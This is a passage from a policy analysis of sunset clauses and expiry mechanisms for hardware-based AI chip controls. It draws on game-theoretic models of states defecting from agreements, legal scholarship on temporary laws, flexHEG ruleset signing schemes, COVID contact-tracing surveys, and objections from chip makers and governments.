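None of this accounts for the special danger of an AI race, in which one side might gain a lasting advantage by cheating first. Aarne and Petrie model two rival powers that have agreed to restrict AI development and use flexHEGs to back up the agreement. Each can keep to the agreement or defect by secretly breaking it. When one discovers that the other has cheated, the agreement collapses and an unrestricted race begins. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and use three other quantities:

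- *U(W)* is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. A value of 2 would mean that a state valued winning twice as highly as continued cooperation.
- *P(doom)* is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a destructive war or the loss of control over AI.
- *P(W|D)* is the probability that a state wins the race if it is the first to defect.

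Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Cooperation is stable if defecting is worth less than 1:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1. The condition becomes 1.35 × P(W|D) < 1, so neither state gains by defecting if the first defector's chance of winning is below 0.74. If inspectors catch cheating quickly, that chance should stay close to 0.5, because the other side can respond before it falls far behind.

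The inputs are rough. Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 as a compromise between states that mainly want to keep what they have (close to 1) and states that want as many resources as possible (between 2 and 10). Their figure for P(doom) draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. They assume the risk would be higher without coordination. The result is sensitive to these choices. Raising U(W) to 2, for example, lowers the threshold from 0.74 to 0.56.

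Similar arithmetic applies to joining the agreement, except that a state already ahead in AI is more likely to win a race. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a state with an 80% chance of winning might join. With the values in their main example it would not, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, more than cooperation. It would join if it thought P(doom) was above about 17%, or if the weaker side offered large enough concessions.

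Aarne and Petrie's model has no end date. The following extension, which is not theirs, adds one and uses the values in their main example. Suppose both states know when the agreement will expire, that they will have received half its value by then, and that an even race will follow. Continued cooperation is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 × (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.84 instead of 1. Defecting now is still worth 1.35 × P(W|D), where P(W|D) is the first defector's chance of winning. The chance above which defection is worth more than cooperation therefore falls from 0.74 to about 0.62. A first defector with a 70% chance of winning would keep to the permanent agreement but break the temporary one.

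The table shows the threshold for other shares, and for an agreement that the states have a 60% chance of making permanent when it expires.

| Share of the agreement's value received before expiry | Threshold if the agreement is certain to end | Threshold with a 60% chance of permanent renewal |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Three quarters | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Half | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| A quarter | 0.56 | 0.67 |
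| None | 0.50 | 0.64 |

As the end date approaches, less of the remaining value lies before it, so the states move down the table. Just before an expiry that is certain to happen, the threshold is 0.5, and any head start makes early defection worthwhile. Finke's warning that developers would prepare to surge ahead in the last months of a limit follows the same logic. Safety research during the agreement would not help much, because even if it removed all danger of catastrophe from the later race, the threshold in the middle row would rise only from 0.62 to 0.65.

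The right-hand column suggests a way to reduce this problem. In the ten-year example, the state had a 60% chance of staying after year two and still valued the exit enough to change its mind about joining. An end date can therefore reassure a cautious state without destabilising the agreement too much, provided the states expect to renew it if it has worked. If they are certain to renew whatever happens, the end date doesn't harm stability, but it also gives no one a way out.

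All these thresholds come from a very simple model. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI, so losing should be worth more than 0. If it were worth 0.3, the threshold for the permanent agreement would drop from 0.74 to 0.68. The model also treats every violation as a complete defection, whereas real states would have to interpret ambiguous behaviour such as a refused inspection. It leaves out firms and chip owners. The direction of the end-date effect is more reliable than the numbers, because it depends only on cooperation being worth more than the race that follows it.

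### Temporary and lasting laws

A legislature can repeal its own laws whether or not they have an end date, but a sunset clause changes who has to act. In the United States, repealing a permanent law and renewing an expiring one both normally require a vote of both houses of Congress and the president's signature. A president who wanted to keep a permanent power over chips could veto its repeal, but if the power had an end date, either house could end it by refusing to renew it.

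*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) shows that American politicians understood why time limits matter from the start. In the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an end date, the president or a single house could block the repeal of a tax law. Alexander Hamilton defended the constitutional rule that Congress may fund an army for only two years at a time, because it forced members to justify the army "by a formal vote in the face of their constituents".

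Gersen recommends temporary laws as the normal response to newly recognised risks. After a frightening event, the public may overestimate the danger, and politicians can rarely resist the pressure to act. A temporary law lets them act immediately and decide again when they know more. It may also make lobbyists more honest, since legislators who were misled at one renewal can punish the lobbyists responsible at the next.

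Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, doubts most of this. Congress can correct a permanent law when the evidence changes. For example, it wrote a ban on HIV-positive foreign travellers into law in 1993 and removed it in 2008 in response to a new scientific consensus. People also underreact to new risks, because they dislike giving up what they have and discount distant losses. If the public is too relaxed about AI, an end date could remove a control when people need it. Frequent meetings with lobbyists may also make legislators more loyal to the lobbyists rather than better informed.

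Gersen admits that temporary laws can produce misleading evidence. If a law requires expensive changes and may soon lapse, firms have a reason to do as little as possible. A chip maker facing a two-year security requirement might add a cheap software check and wait, whereas it might redesign the chip if the requirement were lasting. Congress could then conclude that chip security doesn't work and let the law expire, even though only the software check had been tested.

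Kysar's strongest objection is that legislators and lobbyists profit from renewals. Each approaching deadline gives interest groups a reason to make campaign contributions and keep their lobbyists on retainer. She quotes a member of Congress who, when asked why certain tax breaks were not permanent, replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" Congress had renewed a research tax credit almost continuously for nearly three decades when President Obama proposed making it permanent. Republican senators wrote to him asking for another extension instead. The credit's sunset was in effect nominal, and Kysar distinguishes such provisions from laws that legislators really intend to be temporary.

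Much of her evidence comes from tax law, where end dates make a tax cut look cheaper in official estimates and so help Congress get around its own budget rules. A chip control would cost the government little, so this motive would be weak. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation of Timing Rules*, similarly accept Kysar's argument for tax but object that she applies it too broadly. The lobbying problem could still carry over to chips, because chip makers and the companies that sold the security technology would both have a reason to pay for help each time the control came up for renewal, the former to defeat it and the latter to secure it.

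It is harder to tell whether temporary or permanent laws take more time and money. Kysar argues that renewals crowd out other work, citing a study in which 56% of committee chairs said that expiring laws significantly constrained their agendas. Gersen had pointed out four years earlier that permanent laws need defending too, and that opponents of a short law have a reason to save their money until it is about to expire. He concluded that neither kind always takes less time and money, and Kysar accepts that theory alone can't settle the question. Kysar's argument against temporary laws is more persuasive where a law depends on long-term trust. It is hard to plan a retirement around a pension scheme that might end after ten years, and firms might be equally reluctant to build secure chips for a short-lived rule.

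Legislators' decisions at the deadline vary widely. In Gersen's examples, Congress extended a tax credit for hiring despite extensive evidence that it had little effect, but let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992 and a ban on certain assault weapons expire in 2004. About half the American states adopted sunset laws for their agencies from 1976 onwards. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, found that in several states most of the agencies and laws under review survived, many with changes, and that reviews gave legislatures bargaining power over agencies. Quandt reports in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* that these laws work best when legislators might let something lapse and renewal takes a deliberate decision, and that the dates otherwise become "symbolic deadlines".

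The Regulatory Review's *Reinvigorating Congressional Reauthorization* describes a proposal by the legal scholars Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker to make major laws expire unless Congress renews them. They worry that agencies stretch old laws to cover new problems when Congress is too divided to update them. This argument for regular renewal suits chips well, because a law that defined dangerous hardware in 2027 could easily be out of date by 2032.

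Gersen favours temporary laws for new risks. Kysar prefers lasting laws, but less strongly for emergencies and experiments, which overlap with new risks. The two therefore disagree least about the kind of law that a first chip control would probably be. After several renewals without serious review, however, a chip law would look less like an experiment and more like the research tax credit.

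## Expiry and renewal in proposed chip designs

Under most proposed chip controls, a chip would stop working when its permission to run expired, whereas a temporary law stops applying when it expires. The designs work this way because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a regulator's shutdown signal. Petrie and colleagues point out that the only reliable off switch is a permission that expires. The owner then wants to receive each renewal, because the chip needs it to keep working.

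*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls this a "pause button" because governments could halt large AI projects by declining to renew licences for chips already in use. Whoever can sign the renewals holds this power, and *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model of how to govern AI agents, treats the holder of the signing key as the governing authority. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that gives one party the power to disable chips, so designs for international use divide that power.

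### The basic update scheme

Aarne and Petrie describe a simple version for flexHEG devices:

1. States choose a small set of *approvers*, probably major states or blocs. During assembly, the manufacturer gives each device the information it needs to recognise every approver's digital signature.
2. The approvers negotiate a ruleset and all of them sign it. Devices accept no ruleset that lacks a signature.
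3. The ruleset specifies its own lifetime, which is three months in the example. A clock in the device keeps track.
4. Before the three months are over, the approvers sign a new ruleset and chip owners install it.
5. If an owner has not installed a new ruleset by the deadline, the device locks down or falls back on a restrictive baseline.

The lifetime exists to make owners update. If updates were voluntary, an owner could keep an old ruleset that allowed more. Owners could be required to report which version they run, but they might install the new one, report it and then switch back. Devices can block switching back, but a state could still delay its own update until its rivals had installed stricter rules, and it would then be the only one able to break them.

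With a three-month lifetime, nobody can delay new rules for more than three months. Shorter lifetimes bring new rules into force sooner but give owners more work, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion report on the engineering. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with about one month, while bugs are likely, and lengthening the lifetime as the firmware becomes more reliable. The approvers could shorten it again if AI later develops very quickly.

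These reasons are unrelated to how long the danger from AI will last. The approvers would sign about 80 rulesets over twenty years, each lasting three months.

Requiring every approver's signature makes it hard for one country to use the rules for its own political ends, but it also limits their strictness to what the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. The alternative is a vote. If a new ruleset needed seven votes out of ten, a state with fewer than four votes couldn't block it alone, and the others could agree to slow down a type of chip that only that state used heavily. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. Ansari says that nobody has built a prototype of this kind of shared control, and lists what to do when a signatory doesn't respond among the unsolved problems.

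### When the approvers disagree

If negotiations over the next ruleset fail, all the devices lock down at the deadline. Any approver can therefore refuse to sign until the others make concessions. The danger is greatest if that approver has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because its refusal would then disable its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

Aarne and Petrie propose letting some of the approvers extend the life of the current ruleset. If one signature is enough for an extension, no approver can shut the system down alone. But requiring only one signature also makes cheating easy. Suppose all the approvers sign a stricter ruleset because of new evidence of danger. One of them could also secretly sign an extension of the old ruleset and keep using it in some of its data centres, where the chips could not detect that a newer ruleset existed.

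Aarne and Petrie consider three remedies and find a problem with each. The first is to require more signatures for an extension, but with three approvers, even a simple majority would let two of them threaten the third. The second is to have chips prove which ruleset they are running, but a state could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit when they were in a secret data centre. The third is to keep each approver's signing key inside a device that numbers everything it signs and cannot approve two conflicting rulesets. Researchers have not yet worked out the details of this approach.

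Some people might prefer to keep the veto. If AI development could endanger everyone, it may be reasonable to require every major power's consent for it to continue. Aarne and Petrie think the veto would be more practical if it covered only chips used for research and development, so that a dispute would not shut down AI systems people already depended on.

### Limits on the rule-makers

A *baseline ruleset* guarantees that owners can always do some computing, even after the main ruleset expires. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. Petrie and colleagues describe two kinds of computing that it could protect. A device might allow any computation if it could confirm it was in a small cluster with a slow outside connection. It might also always allow specific tasks that an authority had approved, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards. With a generous baseline,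 most companies that only ran existing models might never need a current ruleset.

The guarantee is valuable because nobody can withdraw it, but this also makes mistakes permanent. An authority might approve a model and discover years later that criminals could misuse it. If engineers found a security flaw in the baseline, they could not fix it without the owners' cooperation. Petrie and Aarne add that the right level is hard to choose, because the main rules achieve little if the baseline allows too much, and owners are hardly better off than under a lockdown if it allows too little. Aarne and Petrie expect the first flexHEG devices to lack a baseline because one would be so difficult to build.

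*Rules about future rules* would restrict what later rulesets could contain. They were central to researcher David Dalrymple's original flexHEG idea. He wanted to prevent later rule-makers from, for example, forcing chips to report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues doubt that this is feasible, at least in early devices. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a computer to apply them. They would also need a permanent layer of firmware that was correct from the start. Fairness is also hard to define, and Aarne and Petrie see no robust way to write a rule against favouring particular states. Rule-makers may also not want to limit their own power.

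A *ratchet* is a simpler restriction, under which rules can only become looser, so owners would know from the start the strictest rules they could face. The approvers could create one by making updates voluntary, because owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. Aarne and Petrie imagine governments using a ratchet after a major AI accident. The governments would first ban all large computations on the new chips, then add exceptions as they learned which computations were safe.

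However, governments could not tighten the rules in response to new evidence of danger or force owners to fix security flaws. A limit on the size of computations would also protect people less as algorithms improved. A ratchet doesn't guarantee that the controls will end either, since the approvers could never loosen them.

### Permanence as a promise to weaker states

Aarne and Petrie consider hard-to-escape rules one of the main attractions of a ruleset agreement for states that are behind in AI, though most chip owners would see such rules as a drawback. No state can rewrite the rules alone, so a leading state cannot suddenly cancel its promises when they become inconvenient.

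A country with a powerful army but a weak AI industry may fear that a rival's AI will soon make its army useless, and be tempted to attack while it still has the advantage. A lasting say over AI could reduce that temptation. For example, the country might get a veto over the largest training runs, or a copy of the AI leader's best model that it could use privately and the leader could not take back. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is a lot to ask of the leader, which would be giving up much of its advantage.

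In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An ordinary promise might not be enough, because penalties that matter to a country today may matter little once it has overwhelming power, and because its leaders or their aims may change. They therefore consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make such a threat extremely difficult or impossible to carry out.

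FlexHEGs might help to prevent developers from building AI with certain dangerous capabilities. Patell and Guest are cautious about this, partly because the technology may be years away and partly because apparently harmless AI could still help scientists invent new weapons. They also warn that a technology able to lock in the behaviour of AI systems indefinitely could lock in bad principles as well as good ones.

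Their analysis also suggests that weaker states may not need a permanent guarantee. A country that expects to catch up with the leader needs protection only until it does. A fifteen-year guarantee might be enough, as long as the leader could not end it early.

A *verification-only agreement* offers much less of this protection. The chips would prove how their owners had used them but would not enforce any rules, and a state could stop cooperating at any time. Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think such an agreement would probably be more stable than a ruleset, provided that verification was enough to deal with the dangers. If one state broke the agreement, the others could respond immediately. Under a ruleset, a state that got around the controls could race ahead while its rivals' chips remained restricted. If that state was also an approver, it could veto any new ruleset that would lift the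 restrictions.

Under verification, every state would keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a dangerous race could begin almost at once if the agreement collapsed. A ruleset would be safer if a state could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for just a few hours, but Aarne and Petrie, writing in 2025, did not find that plausible. Their preference for verification weakens the case for permanence, because the promise to weaker states would last only as long as nobody found a serious flaw in the devices.

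Petrie and colleagues suggest a compromise called a *binding commitment*. A chip owner voluntarily places its chips under a set of rules for a fixed period and cannot withdraw them early. Others can verify this. Of these designs, it is the closest to a law with a sunset clause, because the restrictions lift when the period ends unless the owner renews them. Two rivals could each commit for a year and promise to renew three months before the end. If one failed to renew on time, the other would have three months to prepare. To avoid the problem of who goes first, they could take turns committing a small share of their chips.

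### One refusal, four outcomes

What happens by default when a ruleset expires determines who benefits from a disagreement. Suppose there are three approvers. State A has 60% of the world's flexHEG chips, state B has 35%, and C, a bloc of smaller states, has 5%. The current ruleset expires on 31 March. A and B have signed a replacement that halves the size of the largest permitted training run, but C refuses to sign unless A and B share their best models.

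| Default on expiry | What happens on 1 April | Effect of C's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | All chips stop | C can shut down everyone's AI, including its own |
| Baseline | Small clusters and approved models keep running, but large training runs stop | C can halt the development of advanced AI |
| Majority extension | A and B extend the old ruleset, and all chips keep running | C blocks the stricter limit but cannot stop the chips |
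| Automatic release | All chips run without restrictions | C ends the controls for everyone |

Under lockdown, C has a strong bargaining position because A and B own 95% of the chips that would stop. Ordinary users would suffer too. Some designs are slightly milder. In a licensing scheme that Ansari describes, from the research organisation RAND, chips fall to 1% of normal performance when a licence expires, so a data centre with 10,000 chips would have the computing power of about 100.

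The baseline protects most users but leaves A and B unable to develop new models. C would lose little if it had few advanced AI projects. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline could make extensions unnecessary, though they doubt major states would accept being barred from advanced AI research indefinitely.

The majority extension takes away most of C's power. A and B could renew the old ruleset every three months for years, even though all three approvers had agreed to only three months. But they could not introduce the stricter limit or fix bugs without C, because every approver has to sign updates, including bug fixes and new rules.

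Automatic release favors A, which has 60% of the chips and would gain the most from an unrestricted race, so it would have more reason than C to refuse to sign. By refusing, A could end the guarantee that attracted weaker states whenever it wanted. Owners could also escape the rules by ignoring a new ruleset and waiting for the old one to expire, even if all three approvers had signed the new one. Automatic release therefore suits voluntary commitments much better than rules that approvers impose on others.

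States that wanted the whole system to end in 2040 could not just stop renewing the rulesets, because the chips would lock down or fall back on the baseline. All three approvers would have to sign a final ruleset that removed the restrictions and never expired, and any of them could refuse. To avoid this, they could sign the final ruleset at the beginning and have it take effect in 2040. Petrie and Aarne envisage updates that depend on conditions as well as signatures. The approvers could cancel the release before 2040 only by agreeing unanimously on a new ruleset. The controls would then end in 2040 unless all three approvers wanted to keep them, and until then owners would still have to meet the three-month update deadlines.

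## Whether time limits win acceptance: surveys, a public trial and stated objections

In the formal models, a state may join an agreement because it can leave later. Much of the evidence on whether people think this way comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020, governments asked people to let their phones record whom they had been near, so that health officials could warn anyone exposed to an infected person. As with chip controls, a device reports on its owner to an authority, and some people hope that an end date will make this acceptable. The resemblance is only partial, because phone users are individuals and most of them could refuse.

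### Offering a time limit to people who refused

Lewandowsky, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Public acceptance of privacy-encroaching policies to address the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 1,810 people in the United Kingdom in late March 2020 and 1,446 in mid-April. Each person read about one tracking scheme. The mild scheme was a government app that people could choose to download. Under the severe one, the government tracked every mobile phone and could fine people who broke lockdown. The April survey added a voluntary scheme in which phones exchanged anonymous messages and the government never learned who had met whom. At first, around 70% of people accepted the voluntary schemes and over 60% accepted the severe one.

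After some questions about benefits and harms, the researchers asked again, then asked everyone who still refused whether deleting the data after six months would change their mind. Acceptance rose for every scheme. Lewandowsky and colleagues recommend that governments include a clear sunset clause in any tracking policy and publicize it.

This is weaker support for time limits than it sounds. The researchers put the question only to people who had refused, so acceptance could only go up. They also had no comparison group of refusers who were asked again without a time limit. If 65% of people accept a scheme and a fifth of the rest would accept any follow-up offer, acceptance rises to 72% with or without a time limit.

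The British results may show a similar effect. When the researchers offered people who had refused the severe scheme a right to opt out, total acceptance rose to nearly 90%. As Lewandowsky and colleagues note, the severe scheme with an opt-out closely resembled the mild one, which only about 70% had accepted when they first read about it. The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap, because the researchers asked people whether the severe scheme was acceptable, but asked whether they would download the mild scheme's app themselves.

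The six-month limit also applied only to the data, so the government could have kept tracking people. The equivalent for chips would be to delete old location records while continuing the weekly checks. *Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies* (Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2021) tested a more complete limit in Germany, under which the government would delete the data and stop tracking after six months. At first, between 55% and 64% of people accepted each scheme. Those who refused then considered this limit and other follow-up offers, after which the differences in acceptance between the schemes almost disappeared.

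The German researchers also tracked opinion across four samples totalling 4,357 people. In March 2020, 68% thought it acceptable for the government to have access to people's medical records during the pandemic. By November only 35% did, although infections were rising again. Consent given in an emergency may not last, which is a good reason to ask people again later. But the drop doesn't show that promising to ask again makes people more willing to consent at the start.

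*The acceptability and uptake of smartphone tracking for COVID-19 in Australia* (Garrett, White and colleagues, 2021) compared what people said with what they did. In April 2020, 62% to 70% of people accepted each of three hypothetical schemes. Follow-up offers to people who had refused again raised these figures, to as much as 87% for compulsory tracking through phone networks. The government then launched an app, COVIDSafe, and a new law required it to destroy the data once the app was no longer effective. In surveys that May and June, 44% of people had downloaded it. Those who never intended to do so mostly gave privacy, battery use, distrust of the government or doubts about the app's effectiveness as their main reason. In June, 16% gave the fear that government tracking would become normal, despite the legal requirement to destroy the data.

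### Comparing different time limits

Researchers can test time limits more fairly by showing similar groups the same proposal with different limits. Zhang, Kreps and colleagues did this with 1,883 American smartphone owners in *Americans' perceptions of privacy and surveillance in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). Each read a short news article about a contact-tracing app, in which the researchers randomly varied six features. In some articles the app would expire when health officials declared the pandemic over, and in others it would expire when scientists discovered a successful vaccine. The rest did not mention expiry.

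The expiry condition made no statistically significant difference to how likely people said they were to download the app. Storing the data on users' phones instead of a central server raised that likelihood by 5.4 percentage points.

This result has limits too. Readers who saw nothing about expiry may have assumed that a pandemic app would end with the pandemic, and no version of the article said the app would be permanent. Although every version explained that the app would not identify anyone by name, 31% of readers thought it would send them the names of infected contacts. They could easily have overlooked a detail about expiry as well.

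*52 Weeks Later* (2023) reports a similar result, using descriptions of COVID-19 apps in the United States and Germany. The table shows how some features changed acceptance in its statistical model. A negative number means acceptance was lower than for an app that collected no identifying data (first row), or for one whose description didn't specify the recipient or storage period (other rows).

| Feature of the app | United States | Germany |
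|---|---|---|
| Uniquely identifies each person | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| Sends data to private companies | −0.18 | −0.19 |
| Sends data to law enforcement | −0.25 | −0.26 |
| Keeps data for one month | −0.06 | 0.01 |
| Keeps data until the pandemic ends | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The effects in the first three rows are statistically significant, and those in the last two are not. People cared much more about who would receive their data than about how long the recipient would keep it. If chip owners think the same way, they will care more about who runs the location servers or holds the signing keys than about when the rule ends.

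Some people don't want everything deleted when a temporary measure ends. In a Saudi survey, *Acceptability and Effectiveness of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Applications*, 36% wanted the app to delete its data automatically when the pandemic ended, but 49% preferred to remove the identifying details and keep the rest for research. In an earlier survey of France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19*, 59.9% preferred to keep de-identified data for research. These results fit the argument for lasting controls with strong protections, though old chip records might not be useful to researchers in the way anonymous health data is.

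Attitudes also vary between countries. *Apps Against the Spread* (Utz and Becker, 2020) surveyed about 1,000 people each in China, Germany and the United States about COVID-19 apps. Acceptance was highest in China and lowest in the United States. Chinese participants preferred apps that collected personalised data, while Germans and Americans preferred anonymity. Western surveys may therefore be a poor guide to what chip buyers elsewhere would accept.

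### Time limits as a concession

Two sets of experiments tested time limits on laws and security policies. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) asked 1,639 American adults about proposed laws on drug overdoses or the health of people with Medicaid, the public health insurance for those on low incomes. The laws had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant. Some had no end date, others had an ordinary sunset clause, and others would end or continue depending on an evaluation.

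Sunset clauses did not increase support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. Liberals also became more confident that the sponsors of a conservative law had good intentions and that a future Congress would change the law if it didn't work. Underhill and Ayres hypothesize that liberals judge laws more by their measured results. If so, an end date might reassure a country unsure whether chip controls will work, but do little for one that objects in principle to foreign power over its computers.

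In *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020) asked Jewish Israelis whether to let the security service use physical measures when interrogating terrorism suspects. In the first of three experiments, they divided 1,206 people into 20 groups. Depending on the group, the proposed policy would last from six months to forever, and it was either new or had already been in force for up to five years. They then offered a shorter version to anyone who rejected it.

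Across the experiments, people were more willing to approve a temporary measure when the researchers presented it as a compromise. They were also more willing to extend an existing policy than to approve a new one, even though the researchers had not told them whether it had worked.

This may help explain the conflicting results on phone tracking. A time limit seems to add little when it is one detail in a long description, but it may help when somebody has just refused a longer commitment. Governments and chip firms often bargain by making concessions after a refusal, so the British survey's design may resemble a negotiation more closely than the randomised comparisons do. But a state that accepts a five-year control as a compromise should expect ending it to be harder than blocking it at the start.

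### Stockholm's trial and referendum

Stockholm tried out a congestion charge before letting residents vote on whether to keep it. From 3 January to 31 July 2006, drivers had to pay to cross the boundary of the inner city. Only about a third of residents supported the charge shortly before the trial. During the trial, traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. The charge then stopped on schedule, and much of the traffic returned. In September, residents of the city voted by 51% to 46% to keep the charge, with the remaining ballots blank. Several neighbouring municipalities held their own votes, and most voters there opposed it. The national government made the charge permanent in August 2007, and by 2011 around 70% of the city's residents supported it.

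Most residents opposed the charge at the start, even though they knew it would last only seven months. The time limit probably helped politicians go ahead despite the opposition. Support grew after people had experienced the charge and kept growing once it was permanent. Stockholm is only one city, so it is hard to separate the effect of lighter traffic from that of getting used to paying.

A sunset clause that officials keep renewing would work very differently from the Stockholm trial. In Stockholm the charge stopped before the vote, so residents could compare the streets with and without it. Many of the people who had to pay could also take part in the decision, although suburban drivers had less influence. When officials renew a control before it expires, nobody sees what happens without it, and the people it restricts may have no vote.

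Governments could run a similar trial of location checks. They could use the checks for a year, suspend them for two months, publish what inspectors learned about smuggling, and then ask participating states to vote on a permanent scheme. A trial would work less well for a control meant to prevent a rare catastrophe. Drivers in Stockholm noticed shorter queues within weeks, but a year without an AI disaster would look much the same whether or not the control had helped. Suspending a limit on training would also be dangerous.

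### What chip makers object to

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, published a statement in August 2025 opposing kill switches and backdoors, which are hidden ways to access a device. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued that criminals and hostile governments could exploit any such feature, and that building them in would damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read private messages and turned out to have security flaws.

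These objections concern security and trust. A rule that expired after five years wouldn't answer them, because the weakness would still be in the chip. Reber did accept optional monitoring software that customers knew about and controlled, so he was objecting to features being imposed, not to how long they would last.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund, an American advocacy group that supports the bill, describes a letter in which trade associations asked for years of further review and for proof that the technology works "at a global deployment scale". The Fund replies that nobody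 can provide such proof without first deploying the technology.

Part of the trade associations' objection is about when controls should start, rather than when they should end. A temporary pilot might help answer this objection. For example, a few firms could run location checks for a year and report how often the checks failed or wrongly flagged a chip. Firms might agree because the pilot would produce evidence, even if they expected permanent controls to follow.

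Nvidia may be less worried about feasibility than its trade association is. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that Nvidia's reaction to technical safeguards in private discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that the company never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. Foster is not a neutral source, but independent experts also told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available, with much of it already in Nvidia's products.

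If Foster is right, cost, sales or a dislike of regulation may matter more to Nvidia than feasibility, though we can't tell which from his account. Companies have good reason to choose public objections that will persuade legislators. A draft of the bill that CSIS examined already ruled out features that could disable a chip without due process, so removing the kill switch was not enough to win over the industry association.

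The firms' silence about end dates is only weak evidence that they don't care whether controls expire. A company trying to defeat a bill has little reason to propose an end date, because doing so could look like accepting the control.

### What governments object to

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed to stay within American export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. China's stated objection was about security and foreign control, though the summons also suited its policy of encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips.

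The timing suggests that loosening a restriction does not necessarily make buyers trust the hardware. The United States announced a ban on H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed it a few months later, according to the national security site Lawfare. The summons came soon after the reversal. In December, the US government announced that it would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200. The H20 ban had ended within months without a sunset clause, but buyers could reasonably fear that another would arrive just as quickly, so an end date in a future American rule might not reassure them much.

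Countries friendly to the United States but not among its closest allies have a different complaint. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration introduced in January 2025 and the Trump administration abandoned that May, would have divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies would have had almost unrestricted access to advanced chips. Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore, would have been in the second tier. Each could have imported chips with the combined computing power of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s through 2027, although approved companies could have obtained more.

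In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Barath Harithas argues that second-tier countries would resent depending on Washington's goodwill and being kept a generation behind the leaders. He thinks it naive to expect them to accept "dependency or permanent subordination". Of these objections, this one comes closest to being about duration. But the import cap already covered a fixed period, so adding an end date would not have solved the problem, which was that second-tier countries had no clear way to join the first tier, whatever they did.

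Harithas recommends clear "graduation requirements". Countries with large AI investments could move to an intermediate tier, with higher caps and faster approvals, if they agreed to do more to enforce export controls. Their restrictions would loosen when they met these conditions instead of on a set date, which would give them some influence over the timing.

The caps would also have become stricter in practice as chips improved. CSIS calculates that 50,000 H100s have the same computing power as about 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300 chips, or about 6,400 of the chips it expected by 2027. A country at its limit would have kept the same total computing power, but that total would have shrunk relative to what the leading AI companies used. Such a country might have gained more from an annual review that raised the cap than from a promise to remove it after ten years.

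Harithas's account is an analyst's judgement, not a record of what these governments have said. If, as he expected, they comply in public and complain in private, their official statements would be a poor guide too. Their behaviour might be more informative. If many second-tier countries started to design their own chips even after Washington offered them a route to the top tier, that offer would have failed to win their confidence.

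### What nobody has asked chip owners

None of these surveys asked chip owners about end dates. Phone surveys show how the public responds to a short description, but a data-centre company would have lawyers read the contract and accountants estimate the cost of a shutdown, so it would probably notice details that the public missed, including what happens by default when the time limit expires. Statements by Nvidia and its trade association don't show what owners think either, because sellers and owners have different interests.

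Researchers could show the people who buy chips for cloud companies and universities several versions of the same purchase contract, all requiring weekly location checks. The versions would randomly vary whether the checks ended after two years, five years or never, who ran the servers, and whether the chips kept working if the permission to run them expired. The researchers would then ask how large a discount each buyer would need to accept the contract.

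Suppose buyers wanted an 8% discount to accept permanent checks and a 7% discount to accept checks that ended after five years. The end date would be worth only 1% of the price to them. If a guarantee that the chips would keep working reduced the discount they wanted by 5 percentage points, governments seeking owners' consent would do better to offer that guarantee first.

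## Arms control treaties with and without end dates

Nobody has asked chip owners about end dates, but past agreements show what terms states accept. Koremenos randomly sampled 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. They date from 1925 to 2004, with more than two-thirds concluded between 1970 and 1999. One group of coders judged what made cooperation difficult in each case, and a separate group recorded the terms, so neither group's work could influence the other's.

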